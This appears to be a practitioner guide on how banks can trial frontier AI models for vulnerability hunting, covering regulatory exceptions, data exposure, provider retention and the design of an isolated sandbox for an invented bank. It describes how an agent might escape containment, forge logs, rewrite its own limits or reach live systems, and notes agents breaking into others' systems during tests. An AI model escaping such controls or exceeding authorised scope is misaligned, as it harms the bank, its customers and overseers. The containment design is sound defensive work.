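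KB Kookmin Bank missed out for the second time, leaving it the only one of the five largest banks without an exception. Hackers had taken data on 2,091 of its customers in September, and some observers suspected this had counted against it. An industry source told 서 that it might just be a matter of whose turn came first. If the breach was the reason, the decision is debatable, because a bank that has just lost customer data may be a poor place to connect a powerful attacking tool, but it also urgently needs to find its remaining flaws. The commission should at least tell a rejected bank what to improve.

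Demand for the programme is also hard to judge. *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (도, 2026) reports that a lawmaker said in October that only 20 of the 49 firms eligible for the first round had applied. The lawmaker blamed the one-year limit, because few firms want to build an expensive system they may have to switch off after 12 months. Yet the commission had room for only ten of the 20 applicants. It could attract more firms by saying early what happens when the letters expire, and then admit every firm that meets its standard.

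A third round was expected in the last quarter of 2026, but the commission had not settled its size by September, and the second round ran a month late. The commission has since turned to replacing the separation rule. In June its chairman hoped to lift the rule fully for the most capable firms within the year, according to The Korea Times' *Chief regulator says efforts underway to ease network separation rules*. In November it set up a task force to produce a phased plan by the first quarter of 2027. 도 reported on 1 December that the commission still intended to free firms with strong security from the rule and widen the exceptions for others. A Korean bank planning a trial this winter should assume that the rule still applies.

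Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that the regulator should keep different levels of separation for different systems instead of scrapping the rule. This seems right, because a bank can let a model read the code of its payment service without connecting the model to the live ledger.

*대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에* (류, 2026) reports that the commission also proposed in November making firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 staff run routine vulnerability checks twice a year instead of once. All firms covered by the electronic finance law would have to find and list every piece of technology they own. That list would help with a trial, because a bank cannot test a website it has forgotten it owns.

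### Where ordinary duties apply

British regulators publish what they learn from firms but have added no new rules, as they made clear in their joint statement in May. A UK bank with access to a model can therefore start a trial without joining a queue, but it should first check two existing sets of rules.

Outsourcing rules require a bank to notify its regulator before entering a material outsourcing arrangement, roughly one whose failure could seriously damage the bank or its customers. A four-week trial on a copy of one payment service is probably not material, but a permanent arrangement in which the model checks every software update might be. Operational resilience rules require the bank to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and to stay within that limit. An isolated trial should not cause disruption beyond the limit, but the patches that follow could.

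The bank should write down how it reached these conclusions and tell its supervisor about the trial anyway, so that the supervisor does not first learn of it from the press if something goes wrong. UK banks can also use voluntary guidance issued in June by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint body of authorities and firms. Crisanto and colleagues note that the group expects the time available to fix flaws to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours.

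The European Union has no special scheme for these trials, but the European Central Bank has asked banks to look harder for vulnerabilities, even minor ones, with the AI tools they already have. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks must keep a register of their technology contracts and make sure they specify certain details, such as where the supplier will process data. A provider's standard contract may need changes to comply.

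The European Commission also plans to build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA has some relevant experience because it received Mythos in June. Crisanto and colleagues give no opening date for the platform, and it is unclear whether banks can bring their own systems to it or ENISA will use it only to examine models. A bank should not delay a trial to wait for it.

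Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has required payment companies to store full transaction data only on servers in India. Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters in April that this rule could complicate tests with Mythos, which ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States. The central bank intended to insist that any analysis of Indian customers' data follow the rule.

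The conflict depends on what the bank sends. The 2018 rule covers transaction data, so source code and invented customers may fall outside it. Real payment messages would be covered, and they often turn up in old test files and error logs. Guidance from the Reserve Bank in 2019 lets companies process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. Even if the Reserve Bank extended that allowance to security tests, Anthropic's default of keeping prompts for at least 30 days would exceed the time limit. An Indian bank could ask the provider for an exemption, use an open-weight model on its own machines or make sure that no real payment data enters the trial. It should get the Reserve Bank's view in writing before it chooses.

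Korea's approach has protected firms from some penalties and created a duty to share lessons, but it has admitted only 23 firms in six months. Britain's approach is faster, but a British bank has no comparable promise of leniency if a patch goes wrong. A country without a separation rule would gain little from a Korean-style selection process, but it could still adopt the penalty relief and the duty to share lessons.

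### Lessons from older attack tests

Supervisors have overseen simulated attacks on banks for years. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and DORA now requires similar exercises, known as threat-led penetration tests, at selected financial firms across the EU. In both, specialists study who might attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers without telling most of the bank's security staff. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test and can intervene if it becomes dangerous.

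| | CBEST | DORA testing | Korean AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a firm enters | Usually at a regulator's request | The authority selects firms, which normally test at least every three years | Firms apply and the commission chooses |
| Who sets the scope | The bank proposes important services and the regulator agrees | The bank assesses its critical functions and the authority validates the scope | The firm, within the security uses that the commission allows |
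| Live systems | Yes | Yes, by law | The interim review describes analysis of source code |
| Who attacks | Accredited outside firms | Outside testers, or in-house ones under conditions; the largest eurozone banks must use outsiders | The firm's staff, with frontier models and security software |
| Who sees the results | The bank and its regulators, who publish common themes without naming firms | The bank, with a summary and a repair plan for the authority | The firm, which reports its main findings to the government |

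A bank can borrow much of this for an AI trial. The scope should start from a service that matters to customers, such as making a payment, because a list of servers can easily leave out the supplier or website that an attacker would use. The bank should propose the scope and the supervisor should challenge it, since the bank knows its systems better but may be tempted to leave out embarrassing ones. One named person should have the power to stop the test. Afterwards, the bank should give the supervisor a repair plan with a date and an owner for each fix.

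Unlike CBEST and DORA tests, the sandbox should not use live systems, at least for a first trial. Those tests use them partly to see whether the bank's defenders notice an attack and respond well, which they cannot show on a copy. The testers are also experienced people who can see that a server looks fragile and call the control team before touching it. AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems during tests, so banks have less reason to trust their judgement. Secrecy is also unhelpful in a sandbox, because the overseers need to know exactly what the model is doing.

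An isolated AI trial cannot replace a DORA test, because a DORA test must run on live systems. The two work best in sequence. A bank can first use the model to find and fix flaws on a copy of its systems, then hire human testers to see whether its staff would catch someone exploiting the flaws that remain. If those testers want to use a frontier model, the bank and the supervisor should agree on this beforehand, because it would put an AI agent on the live network.

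The older tests are also slow. EU rules require the active attack phase of a DORA test to last at least 12 weeks, whereas the Korean firms' models read millions of lines of code within hours. A test every three years is also too infrequent when models improve every few months. Supervisors will need a lighter process for AI trials, perhaps a short notice before each one and a fuller review once a year. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has taken a similar step in its own inspections by creating a division for targeted checks, which take far less time than a full review.

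### Two FCA schemes with similar names

The FCA runs two schemes that a bank could mistake for permission to carry out a security trial. In one, AI Live Testing, firms try out AI applications they want to use in their business. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays and UBS. The group's projects include checks for money laundering, help with investments and AI agents that make payments. The FCA and its technical partner Advai help the firms manage the risks and monitor the results. Testing finishes at the end of 2026, and the FCA will publish an evaluation in early 2027.

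The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA launched with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, is for an earlier stage and gives firms computing power, data and technical help to experiment with AI products. Neither scheme is designed for a bank that wants to test its payment service by having a model attack it. A bank in AI Live Testing might still want that kind of test, because an agent that makes payments is a new target for thieves.

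### What the agreement should contain

Where a formal scheme exists, the supervisor's letter will contain most of the agreement. Otherwise, the bank can set out the proposed terms in two or three pages and ask the supervisor to confirm that it has no objection. The supervisor may refuse to approve the document, because approval would make it partly responsible for the outcome, but even an acknowledgement helps to prevent later disputes.

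The hardest item to negotiate will probably be how the supervisor treats the flaws a bank finds. A frontier model may find hundreds of weaknesses in a bank's systems, some of them years old. If the supervisor treats each one as evidence of a breach, the next bank will search less thoroughly. Korea's relief deals with outages and does not settle this. A fair compromise would be for the supervisor not to penalise a bank merely for discovering a flaw, as long as the bank reports serious flaws promptly and fixes them on an agreed schedule. The supervisor should still be able to act if the bank knew about a flaw before the trial and ignored it.

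In the table, "inferred" marks terms that follow from the risks of a trial and do not come from one of the schemes above.

| Item | What to write down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal relief | The rule that the supervisor is suspending, for whom and until when | Korea's one-year no-action letter |
| Purpose | Security testing only, with no use of the model for other business | Korea |
| Scope | The services and systems under test, and who must agree to changes | CBEST and DORA |
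| Substitute controls | The safeguards that replace any suspended rule, including checks on data leaving the bank | Korea |
| Responsible person | A security chief with no competing technology role | Korea |
| Power to stop | Who can halt the trial | CBEST and DORA |
| Emergency notice | How quickly the bank must tell the supervisor if the model leaves the test environment | Inferred |
| Report | The lessons the supervisor will receive and when | Korea; the deadline is inferred |
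| Sensitive details | No working exploits in routine reports | Inferred |
| Repairs | A dated plan for fixing serious flaws | CBEST and DORA |
| Outages | Which failures escape a penalty, and the duties to restore service and protect customers | Korea |
| Discovered flaws | No penalty for the discovery alone | Inferred |
| Data location | The countries where the provider may process and store the bank's data | DORA's contract rules; India's storage rule for payment data |
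| Change of model | Whether a new model or a reduction in its safeguards needs fresh agreement | Inferred |
| End of the trial | When the bank must close the connections, and what happens if the relief expires before the repairs are finished | Inferred |

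## Deciding what code, data and systems the model may see

A model given no information about a bank has to attack as an outsider would, by sending requests and studying the replies. With the source code, it can find a line that fails to check who owns an account. With a network diagram as well, it can work out whether a thief who exploited that line could reach the ledger. The same material would help a real thief, so the bank has to decide how much to show the model.

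Showing the model too little can also cause problems. Firms told the FCA that without context, such as how systems support important services, models can produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to check or act on. The Bank of England's September summary suggests limiting what a model takes in, for example by excluding certain code repositories, sensitive intellectual property or higher-risk parts of the business, but leaves each firm to decide what to exclude.

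The bank can judge each item by how much it would improve the findings and how quickly the bank could make a leaked copy worthless. Customers' names fail on both counts, because they rarely help a model find flaws and the bank cannot change them. A password is easy to replace, but the model seldom needs a real one. Source code is harder to judge because it is often the most useful thing the bank can provide but would take years to rewrite. However, a stolen copy loses much of its value once the bank has fixed the flaws in it.

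### Starting with the purpose

In May 2026 the NCSC published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities*. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency wants organisations to ask first what they are trying to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. The agency also warns that finding flaws can make security worse if a team has no process for fixing them.

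The NCSC also urged organisations to concentrate on flaws that attackers can exploit. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities entered the main public catalogue in 2025, while the US cyber security agency listed about 400 that attackers had newly exploited. Only around 40 of those were zero-days, meaning that no patch was available when the attacks began. These figures are limited evidence about a bank's private code, which no public catalogue covers, but they support choosing a service that an attacker could reach and profit from.

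The guidance also covers leaks, infrastructure security, sandboxing, access to live systems, the model's permissions, data retention and the law, including which countries' laws apply to a hosted model. A clear purpose makes most of these easier to settle. To find mistakes in the code that approves payments, the model needs that code and little else. To check whether one customer could steal from another, it needs a running system with realistic settings and accounts. A purpose such as "test our security" rules nothing out, so engineers will tend to hand over whatever seems useful at the time.

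### Choosing the target

The Bank of England distinguishes source code, production-like test environments, outward-facing systems and live production networks.

Most banks should start with source code alone. A model that only reads files cannot take a payment service down, so the main danger is a leak. The model can find missing checks, faulty calculations and passwords that a programmer left behind, but it cannot see how the bank has set up the live service. For example, the code may contain a daily transfer limit that an administrator has switched off in the live service. The model may also report a serious flaw that another defence already blocks.

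The UK government avoided most of the risk of leaking code by starting with public code. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which the Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI to scan public code repositories across government. A bank can likewise start with the open-source components of its payment service and learn how its harness behaves before sending the model anything confidential.

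A production-like copy is a running replica with the same software versions and settings as the live service. The model can try to steal invented money from it, which shows the bank how small flaws combine. But the bank has to reveal much more about how it arranges its systems. The copy may also contain real customer records and working passwords, because engineers sometimes build test systems by duplicating live ones. A copy is a good first target for a bank that already scans its code thoroughly and wants to know which flaws a thief could actually use.

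Outward-facing systems include websites, mobile apps and connections to business partners. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC recommends starting with them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December, after the AI Security Institute published its GPT-6.2 Astra results, the NCSC also advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. South Korea's autumn breaches support that advice, since they mostly came through such systems. Testing from outside requires no confidential documents and may find a forgotten login page. However, an agent that attacks these systems over the internet is working outside a sandbox, on systems that customers are using and some of which run on suppliers' machines.

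To follow the NCSC's advice without taking that risk, the bank can test its outward-facing services first but do so in isolation, beginning with their code and then using a copy. Ordinary scanning tools can search the internet for forgotten pages. Starting with an agent on the live website makes sense only if the bank can obtain neither the code nor a copy, and everyone whose machines are involved has given permission.

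Testing on a live internal network can reveal problems that a copy leaves out, such as a forgotten connection to another company or an employee who has kept access from three previous jobs. But a live network should never be the first target, especially for a model with reduced safeguards. The Bank of England mentions attack simulations run by people, which suggests a compromise for later tests in which the model proposes each step and an experienced tester decides whether to take it.

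### What the provider keeps

When an agent using a hosted model opens a file, the contents normally become part of the prompt sent to the provider or cloud company. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* complained that "all traffic" from an agent therefore amounts to the entire codebase it works on, which is fairly accurate for a thorough trial.

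Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for at least 30 days, so it would still hold some of the bank's material from a four-week trial until about eight weeks after the trial began. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that its staff cannot read this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic may also keep flagged material for longer than 30 days.

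Those exceptions matter more to a bank than to most customers, because a security trial consists largely of the activity that such systems are built to detect. The bank should assume that a reviewer may read some of its code and that Anthropic may keep some of it for months. According to the statement quoted in the forum discussion, Anthropic has promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. The bank should have that promise written into its contract.

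Anthropic keeps the data because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. The company expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers" and saw a real risk to its business, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Retention may also help a bank if a thief steals its login details, since the provider could use the stored records to spot the misuse.

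Under *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI does not keep eligible developer-platform customers' prompts or answers after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Daybreak customers must arrange zero retention separately.

OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing, the extra safety process required for GPT-6 Cyber, to detect danger across several interactions while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI had not published the technical details when it previewed the system in August, but it promised a white paper for September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The bank's security team should study that paper before relying on the system.

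On retention alone, OpenAI's terms are better for a bank that qualifies. Anthropic has offered some customers temporary zero retention, but only for Fable models. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a customer keep the monitoring data in cloud storage it controls. A bank with Mythos access should ask whether it can use these safeguards. Anthropic does not list Opus 5.5 among the models subject to the 30-day rule, but a bank using it with reduced safeguards should check the verification programme's retention terms.

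The way a bank connects to Claude also affects who holds its data. If it uses a covered model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Amazon or Google holds the retained data. If it connects directly or through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds it. A bank that already runs its payment service on Amazon's machines may prefer Bedrock, if its approval allows that, because one fewer company would hold its code. A bank that has zero retention for other work with Claude can turn on retention only in a separate workspace for the trial.

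Anthropic warns that zero retention may not cover data that third-party websites process during a web search. A model that looks up an error message could send the name of an internal server to an outside website, so the bank should turn web search off. Its engineers can store copies in the test environment of the public manuals the model needs.

Both providers let some customers control the encryption keys for their stored data, according to Anthropic and to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. This is useful, but it doesn't hide the data from the model, which must read the code to test it. An older NCSC post, *ChatGPT and large language models*, notes that a company with a different approach to privacy may later buy the provider. The contract should bind any new owner to the same terms.

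### Leaks through contractors, logs and old passwords

A bank that buys a ready-made harness or hires a testing firm may give another company access to its code and the model's answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) pointed to several high-profile leaks in 2025 that came from compromised third-party services. It advises organisations to examine how a vendor handles data and to require suppliers to report incidents when they discover them. For a trial, the bank should also find out where the contractor stores copies and get the contractor's written confirmation that it has deleted them.

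The bank's logs can also expose sensitive data. Overseers need a record of what the model did, but that record may include whatever the model read. If the model opens a settings file containing a password, the password may end up in both the provider's stored prompts and the bank's log. Some banks automatically forward logs to an outside monitoring company, so engineers should check where the trial's logs go. The bank should restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

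Programmers sometimes paste a password into code to get something working and forget to take it out. Before the model sees anything, engineers should run a secret scanner, which searches code for text that looks like a password or key. They should also give the model only the current version of the code, because version-control software keeps deleted lines in its history. Scanners recognise long random keys more easily than passwords made of ordinary words, so engineers should also make sure that no password or key in the test copy works on a live system.

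If the scanner finds a working password, engineers should delete it from the copy and change it on the live system, since everyone with access to that code may have seen it. They should also record the exposure in the trial's findings, or the final report will omit a real weakness.

Invented customer records are safer than real ones with the names removed, because a salary, a mortgage payment and a monthly transfer to a particular clinic may be enough to identify someone. But the invented records need the irregularities of real ones, such as joint accounts, closed accounts and surnames with apostrophes, because flaws often appear only in unusual cases.

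A bank should keep some repositories out of the model's reach entirely, such as those holding its fraud-detection rules. The harness must enforce this, because a model may open a folder even when instructed not to. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends running the AI through a service account, a login for a program instead of a person, with only the permissions it needs. The bank can then block the model from the fraud repository by giving that account no permission to open it.

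### Software the bank does not own

A bank needs the owner's consent to test someone else's system, and the test must stay within what the owner agreed to. OpenAI's abuse policy forbids activity "in excess of granted authorization", so a bank with a supplier's consent to test its module on the bank's machines still cannot let the model attack the supplier's update server. In Britain, unauthorised access to a computer can also be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

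Open-source components are usually the easiest to include, because their licences let anyone read and run the code. Commercial software is harder to include, even when it runs on the bank's own machines, because the bank has only a licence for the program, and many licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer it. Even if the bank holds the source code and may test it, sending it to an AI company may break a promise to keep it confidential. The bank should therefore ask the supplier separately whether it may test the software and whether it may show the code to a named AI company.

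A supplier that runs the software on its own machines has more reason to refuse, because an attack could affect its other customers. Large cloud companies generally publish rules that let customers test the machines they rent, but not the shared equipment underneath. Written permission should name the software version, the dates, the permitted methods and the person who will receive any findings.

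If the supplier refuses, the bank can replace the missing part with a stand-in, a simple program that gives prepared answers. The model can then test how the bank's code handles false or malformed data from the supplier's system. The bank can also ask the supplier to run its own trial. Some firms told the FCA that they already ask suppliers how they use AI to find vulnerabilities, how they check the results and tell customers, and whether they can fix flaws quickly. Some smaller suppliers may struggle to do this, as the Bank of England noted, because they have fewer engineers. If an important supplier can neither test its software nor let the bank do so, the bank should consider replacing it.

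### An invented bank sorts its payment service

Larkfield is an invented British bank with 900,000 customers. It has Anthropic's Red Team Access and wants to know whether someone with an ordinary account could move money out of another customer's account. Reading the code would not fully answer that, so Larkfield will also build a running copy of the system.

Larkfield first works through the topics in the NCSC's guidance. The bank already uses ordinary code scanners, but these don't check whether flaws could be combined to carry out a theft, so it has a good reason to use a frontier model. Two engineers who know the payment service will be free for three months to check and fix what the model finds. That is enough for one service, but not for adding the mortgage system, as a director had wanted. The bank's lawyers confirm which countries' laws will apply to the data, and the security team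 accepts that Anthropic will hold the prompts for at least 30 days. The team then sorts the material.

| Item | Decision | What the model gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source components | Allowed | The exact versions in live use | The code is already public |
| Payment service source code | Allowed after cleaning | The current version, without its history, after a secret scan | The model needs it, but old versions may contain passwords |
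| Settings files | Allowed after cleaning | The live settings, with new passwords | A wrong setting could make the theft possible |
| Network diagram | Allowed after cleaning | The part around the payment service, with invented machine names and addresses | The model needs the connections but not the real addresses |
| Customer records | Excluded | 5,000 invented customers, including awkward cases | Real identities add nothing to the test |
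| Encryption keys | Excluded | New keys that work only in the copy | A thief could use live keys to read or forge payment messages |
| Fraud-alert limits | Excluded | Invented limits | A thief who knew the real limits could stay below them |
| Old error logs | Excluded | Nothing | They may contain real payments and would take too long to clean |
| Supplier's fraud-checking module | Excluded unless the supplier consents | A stand-in that approves or rejects test payments | The licence forbids Larkfield to show the code to others |

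These exclusions make the test less realistic. If the model steals £9,000 from an invented customer, Larkfield won't know whether its real fraud checks would have stopped the payment. The fraud team already knows the real limits, so it can compare the attack with them afterwards without showing them to the model. The supplier's module is a bigger gap, because nobody at Larkfield can say whether the module has a flaw.

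During the trial, the model may get stuck and request something on the excluded list, and an engineer who wants results will be tempted to paste it in. Larkfield therefore requires the head of security to approve any addition and record the reason. Starting with too little delays the trial by a few days while the bank adds the missing files, but the bank has no reliable way to take back a file it has already sent.

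## Building the isolated test environment

Anthropic and OpenAI run their restricted models, Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra, on their own computers or a cloud company's, and a bank sends the models text and gets text back. The bank therefore cannot completely seal its test environment, which needs at least one outside connection to reach the model. Much of the design work goes into ensuring that there is only one connection and that it carries only the intended traffic.

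The model's commands run on a separate machine from the model itself. The model reads a prompt and returns an answer, which may include a command to run. The harness, on the bank's side, passes the command to the machine that executes it and sends the result back to the model. Only the harness needs the outside connection. The machine that executes the commands and the copy of the payment service under attack can both run without one.

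The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's four-level scale of network restrictions, which runs from unrestricted network access to no external access and a locally run model. A bank using a hosted model can get close to the most restrictive level but cannot reach it.

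In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the trial, which involves attacking a bank's payment code. In its August advice, however, the NCSC allows for particularly high-risk work and considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach to it. Whoever approves the trial should know that a hosted model does not meet this standard.

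### Where the model runs

A direct connection to the provider is the simplest arrangement. The harness sends each prompt, encrypted, over the internet to the provider's published address, which every other customer also uses. If the bank's firewall lets any test machine reach that address, a dishonest employee could send source code to a personal account with the same provider, and the firewall would not detect anything unusual.

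Banks can also reach some models through a cloud company. Such a model runs on the cloud company's machines, and the bank's account only has permission to call it, although people often describe the model as running in the customer's account. The cloud company may still offer a private link that keeps prompts off the public internet, and the bank can use its existing tools to decide which machines may call the model.

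The terms vary by model, and the documentation can be confusing. *Claude Mythos 5*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists the model in only one region, northern Virginia, so a British bank's prompts would go to the United States. It also tells customers to choose a setting that permits Amazon to share their data with the provider. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes that setting as a legacy one and says Amazon does not share content with providers today. It also says Amazon keeps prompts sent to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may review them, but it does not mention Mythos. A bank should get a written answer about Mythos before it sends any code.

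AWS customers can choose the retention setting for a whole account in one region or for a single project. InfoQ (2026) describes a policy that forbids retention across an organisation except in named accounts with an approved use. This policy prevents an engineer on another team from sending customer records to a model that retains them.

At Anthropic's request, AWS withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users on 12 June, three days after launch, so using a cloud company did not protect anyone from the June export directive.

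Only an open-weight model on the bank's own machines can reach the NCSC's highest level. Engineers download the model, check that the file matches the one its developer published, copy it into the environment and disconnect. No prompts leave the bank, but the bank gets a weaker model and has to pay for powerful hardware. It must still protect its other systems, because a machine with no internet connection may have a forgotten link to the ledger. The model should run on a different machine from the one that executes its commands. If one machine did both, an agent that took control of it could rewrite its own limits.

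For a first trial with a restricted model, the best route is usually the one that shows the code to the fewest new companies. A bank whose payment service already runs in the cloud should probably access the model through its cloud provider, if its approval allows this, and a bank that runs the service on its own premises should connect directly to the model's developer. An open-weight model is better for code that the bank would not send to anyone. Larkfield, the invented bank with 900,000 customers, connects directly to Anthropic to test its payment service, but could later use an open-weight model to test its fraud rules.

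### Separating the machines

Larkfield's engineers start with an empty network and new accounts rather than part of the bank's own test network. Existing test networks tend to share a login system, a backup service or a monitoring tool with the rest of the bank, and each of these is a possible way out of the sandbox.

The new network has four zones. The workbench runs the model's commands. The target zone holds the copy of the payment service. The control zone holds the harness and a gateway, which is the only machine allowed to contact Anthropic. The log store has a separate account and its own administrators. This layout follows the NCSC's advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, to separate the place where an agent runs from its supporting infrastructure and from the model service.

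The NCSC has a similar scale for computers, from running an agent on a machine shared with other work to running it on dedicated hardware. Many harnesses run commands in containers, which are quick to create. But all the containers on a computer share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. Larkfield chose its model because the model is good at finding flaws, so the engineers use virtual machines, each with its own operating system, on dedicated hardware.

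They also set restrictions in the operating system, not just in the harness. NVIDIA's red team points out that operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it starts. A harness rule might block a program by name but miss a script that launches it.

The engineers then build the copy with the live service's installation scripts and add the cleaned files and invented customers. They don't restore a backup, which would be quicker, because that would undo the cleaning. They also search the copied settings for the addresses of live machines, since a programmer may have typed one in years ago.

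The payment service also depends on systems that Larkfield cannot copy, such as the national payment network and the company that sends text messages to customers. The engineers write a stand-in for each. Inside the environment, the real system's name points to the stand-in, so the payment software needs no changes. If the engineers forget one, the name doesn't resolve and the request fails, which is inconvenient but safe because nothing reaches the real system.

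Stand-ins can also show that an attack worked, for example if the one for the payment network records an order to send £9,000 from an invented customer to a thief. They should not always respond as expected. Larkfield's sometimes reply late, twice or not at all, because payment software often goes wrong when the outcome of a payment is unclear.

### Closing the ways out

The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except the gateway's connection to Anthropic. The NCSC recommends blocking by default and listing the permitted connections. Where a list is too crude, it suggests a proxy, a machine that relays requests and can hold an unusual connection until a person approves it. The six agencies also recommend human approval for outgoing network traffic. Nobody can approve thousands of prompts one by one, so Larkfield requires approval to add an address to the list, but not to send each prompt.

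To stop anyone from using a personal account, the gateway attaches Larkfield's own login to every request and removes any other. It also blocks requests to any model except the approved one.

Two less obvious exits need closing. A program can hide data in the lookups that computers use to find the address for a name, so the workbench uses a lookup service that lists only the names inside the environment. A machine rented from a cloud company can often get temporary passwords for the customer's account from a special internal address. If Larkfield built its environment in the cloud, it would have to block the workbench from that address.

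During the trial the model will need software that is not installed, such as a library for reading a particular message format. Larkfield keeps a local store of approved packages for this purpose. Engineers download each package outside the environment, scan it, record its version and copy it in. Many agents would otherwise download packages from a public collection, which requires a route to the internet and risks installing malicious packages that attackers publish under names resembling real ones.

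The package store must hold the files itself, because some stores fetch missing items from the internet on request, which would put a connected machine within the model's reach. This restriction slows the trial, because the model may have to wait half a day for a missing library. A practice run on harmless code will show what the model tends to request, so engineers can stock most of it beforehand.

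### Passwords, logs and limits

The NCSC counts every password, key and open session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. It recommends making these credentials as short-lived as practical and, where possible, using a proxy to add them to requests so that the agent never sees them. Larkfield's gateway adds the Anthropic login this way, so the model cannot leak it. The passwords in the copy work only there and expire when the run ends. Engineers who follow a supplier's quick-start guide may create long-lived credentials instead. AWS's sample instructions for Mythos 5, for example, include a step to generate a long-term key.

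The log store accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones until a set date. The NCSC recommends collecting the agent's transcripts together with records of logins, proxy activity and network traffic. Records from the firewall and gateway are the most reliable, because an agent that took over the workbench could make the workbench send false entries. The overseers can also compare the records. If the transcript shows the model reading a file while the firewall shows it trying 400 addresses, they should stop the run and find out why.

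The gateway also adds up the cost of each run and ends the run if it reaches a set limit. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a useful guide to the sums involved. It describes a two-week exercise in which several models attacked a copy of the institute's research platform. For under £150, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model fees.

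Larkfield sets a limit of £200 and eight hours per run. The limit mainly stops an agent stuck in a loop or a thief using the bank's account. It may also cut off a promising attack, since AISI thinks larger budgets could yield more results. Larkfield therefore records a run that hits the limit as unfinished, even if it found nothing. Every run also ends by five o'clock, because the NCSC suggests holding early experiments in office hours, when more people can watch.

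### Stopping the model and starting again

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. As Turner explains, this may take more than stopping the AI process. A script that is already running can finish without the model that started it, so one that is trying 10,000 passwords will carry on after the harness has closed.

Larkfield's stop control first closes the gateway, so the model cannot see results or issue commands. It then cuts the workbench's network connection, which isolates any program still running. It also cancels the passwords and freezes the virtual machines. Freezing the machines is as safe as deleting them, and it preserves investigators' best evidence of what the model did.

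The control runs on a separate computer with its own login and its own line to the firewall, and the workbench cannot contact it. It also works automatically. The log store and the overseers' console each send the gateway a signal every 30 seconds, and the gateway closes if either signal stops, so a broken log ends the run. Before each run, the engineers test the control on a harmless program that would keep going if only the harness stopped. The bank must also decide who may use the control.

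After a run, the engineers save the findings, destroy the workbench and the target, and rebuild both from a clean image (a stored copy that no model has touched). This removes any exploits or hidden programs the model left behind. It also gives every run the same starting point, so the bank can compare one model or set of instructions with another. If someone has used the stop control, the engineers keep the frozen machines until they know why it was used.

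Copying out the findings briefly opens another route out of the test environment. Larkfield's engineers copy them manually, in one direction, and take only plain text, because a document that can run code could attack the computer of whoever opens it.

The table shows which of the five risks each layer reduces. "Escape" means the model reaches systems outside the test, and "misuse" includes misuse by dishonest staff and by thieves.

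| Layer | Risks it reduces | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network and accounts | Escape, disruption | The model may reach other bank machines, though its passwords should not work there |
| Copy of the target | Disruption, data leak | A leftover live address or real record may be inside; the firewall should still contain it |
| Stand-ins | Escape, disruption | The software tries to contact the real service, and only the firewall stops it |
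| Outgoing traffic block | Escape, data leak, leak of findings | Code and exploits can leave, and the logs may be the only sign |
| Local package store | Escape, misuse | A malicious package runs inside but has no easy way to send out what it finds |
| Short-lived passwords | Escape, misuse | A thief can use a stolen password, but only inside and for a few hours |
| Separate logs | Misuse; they also help staff to notice the other risks | The other layers still work, but the bank cannot prove what happened |
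| Spending and time limits | Misuse, escape | A run continues until somebody notices |
| Stop control | Escape, misuse, disruption | Staff can still unplug the machines or ask the provider to suspend the account |
| Clean rebuild | Leak of findings, escape | Old exploits and hidden programs carry over into the next run |

### One command from start to finish

Suppose the model reads Larkfield's code and infers that the payment service may not check who owns the account it debits. It writes a short script that logs in as one invented customer and tries to send £50 from another's account, then submits the script to the harness to run.

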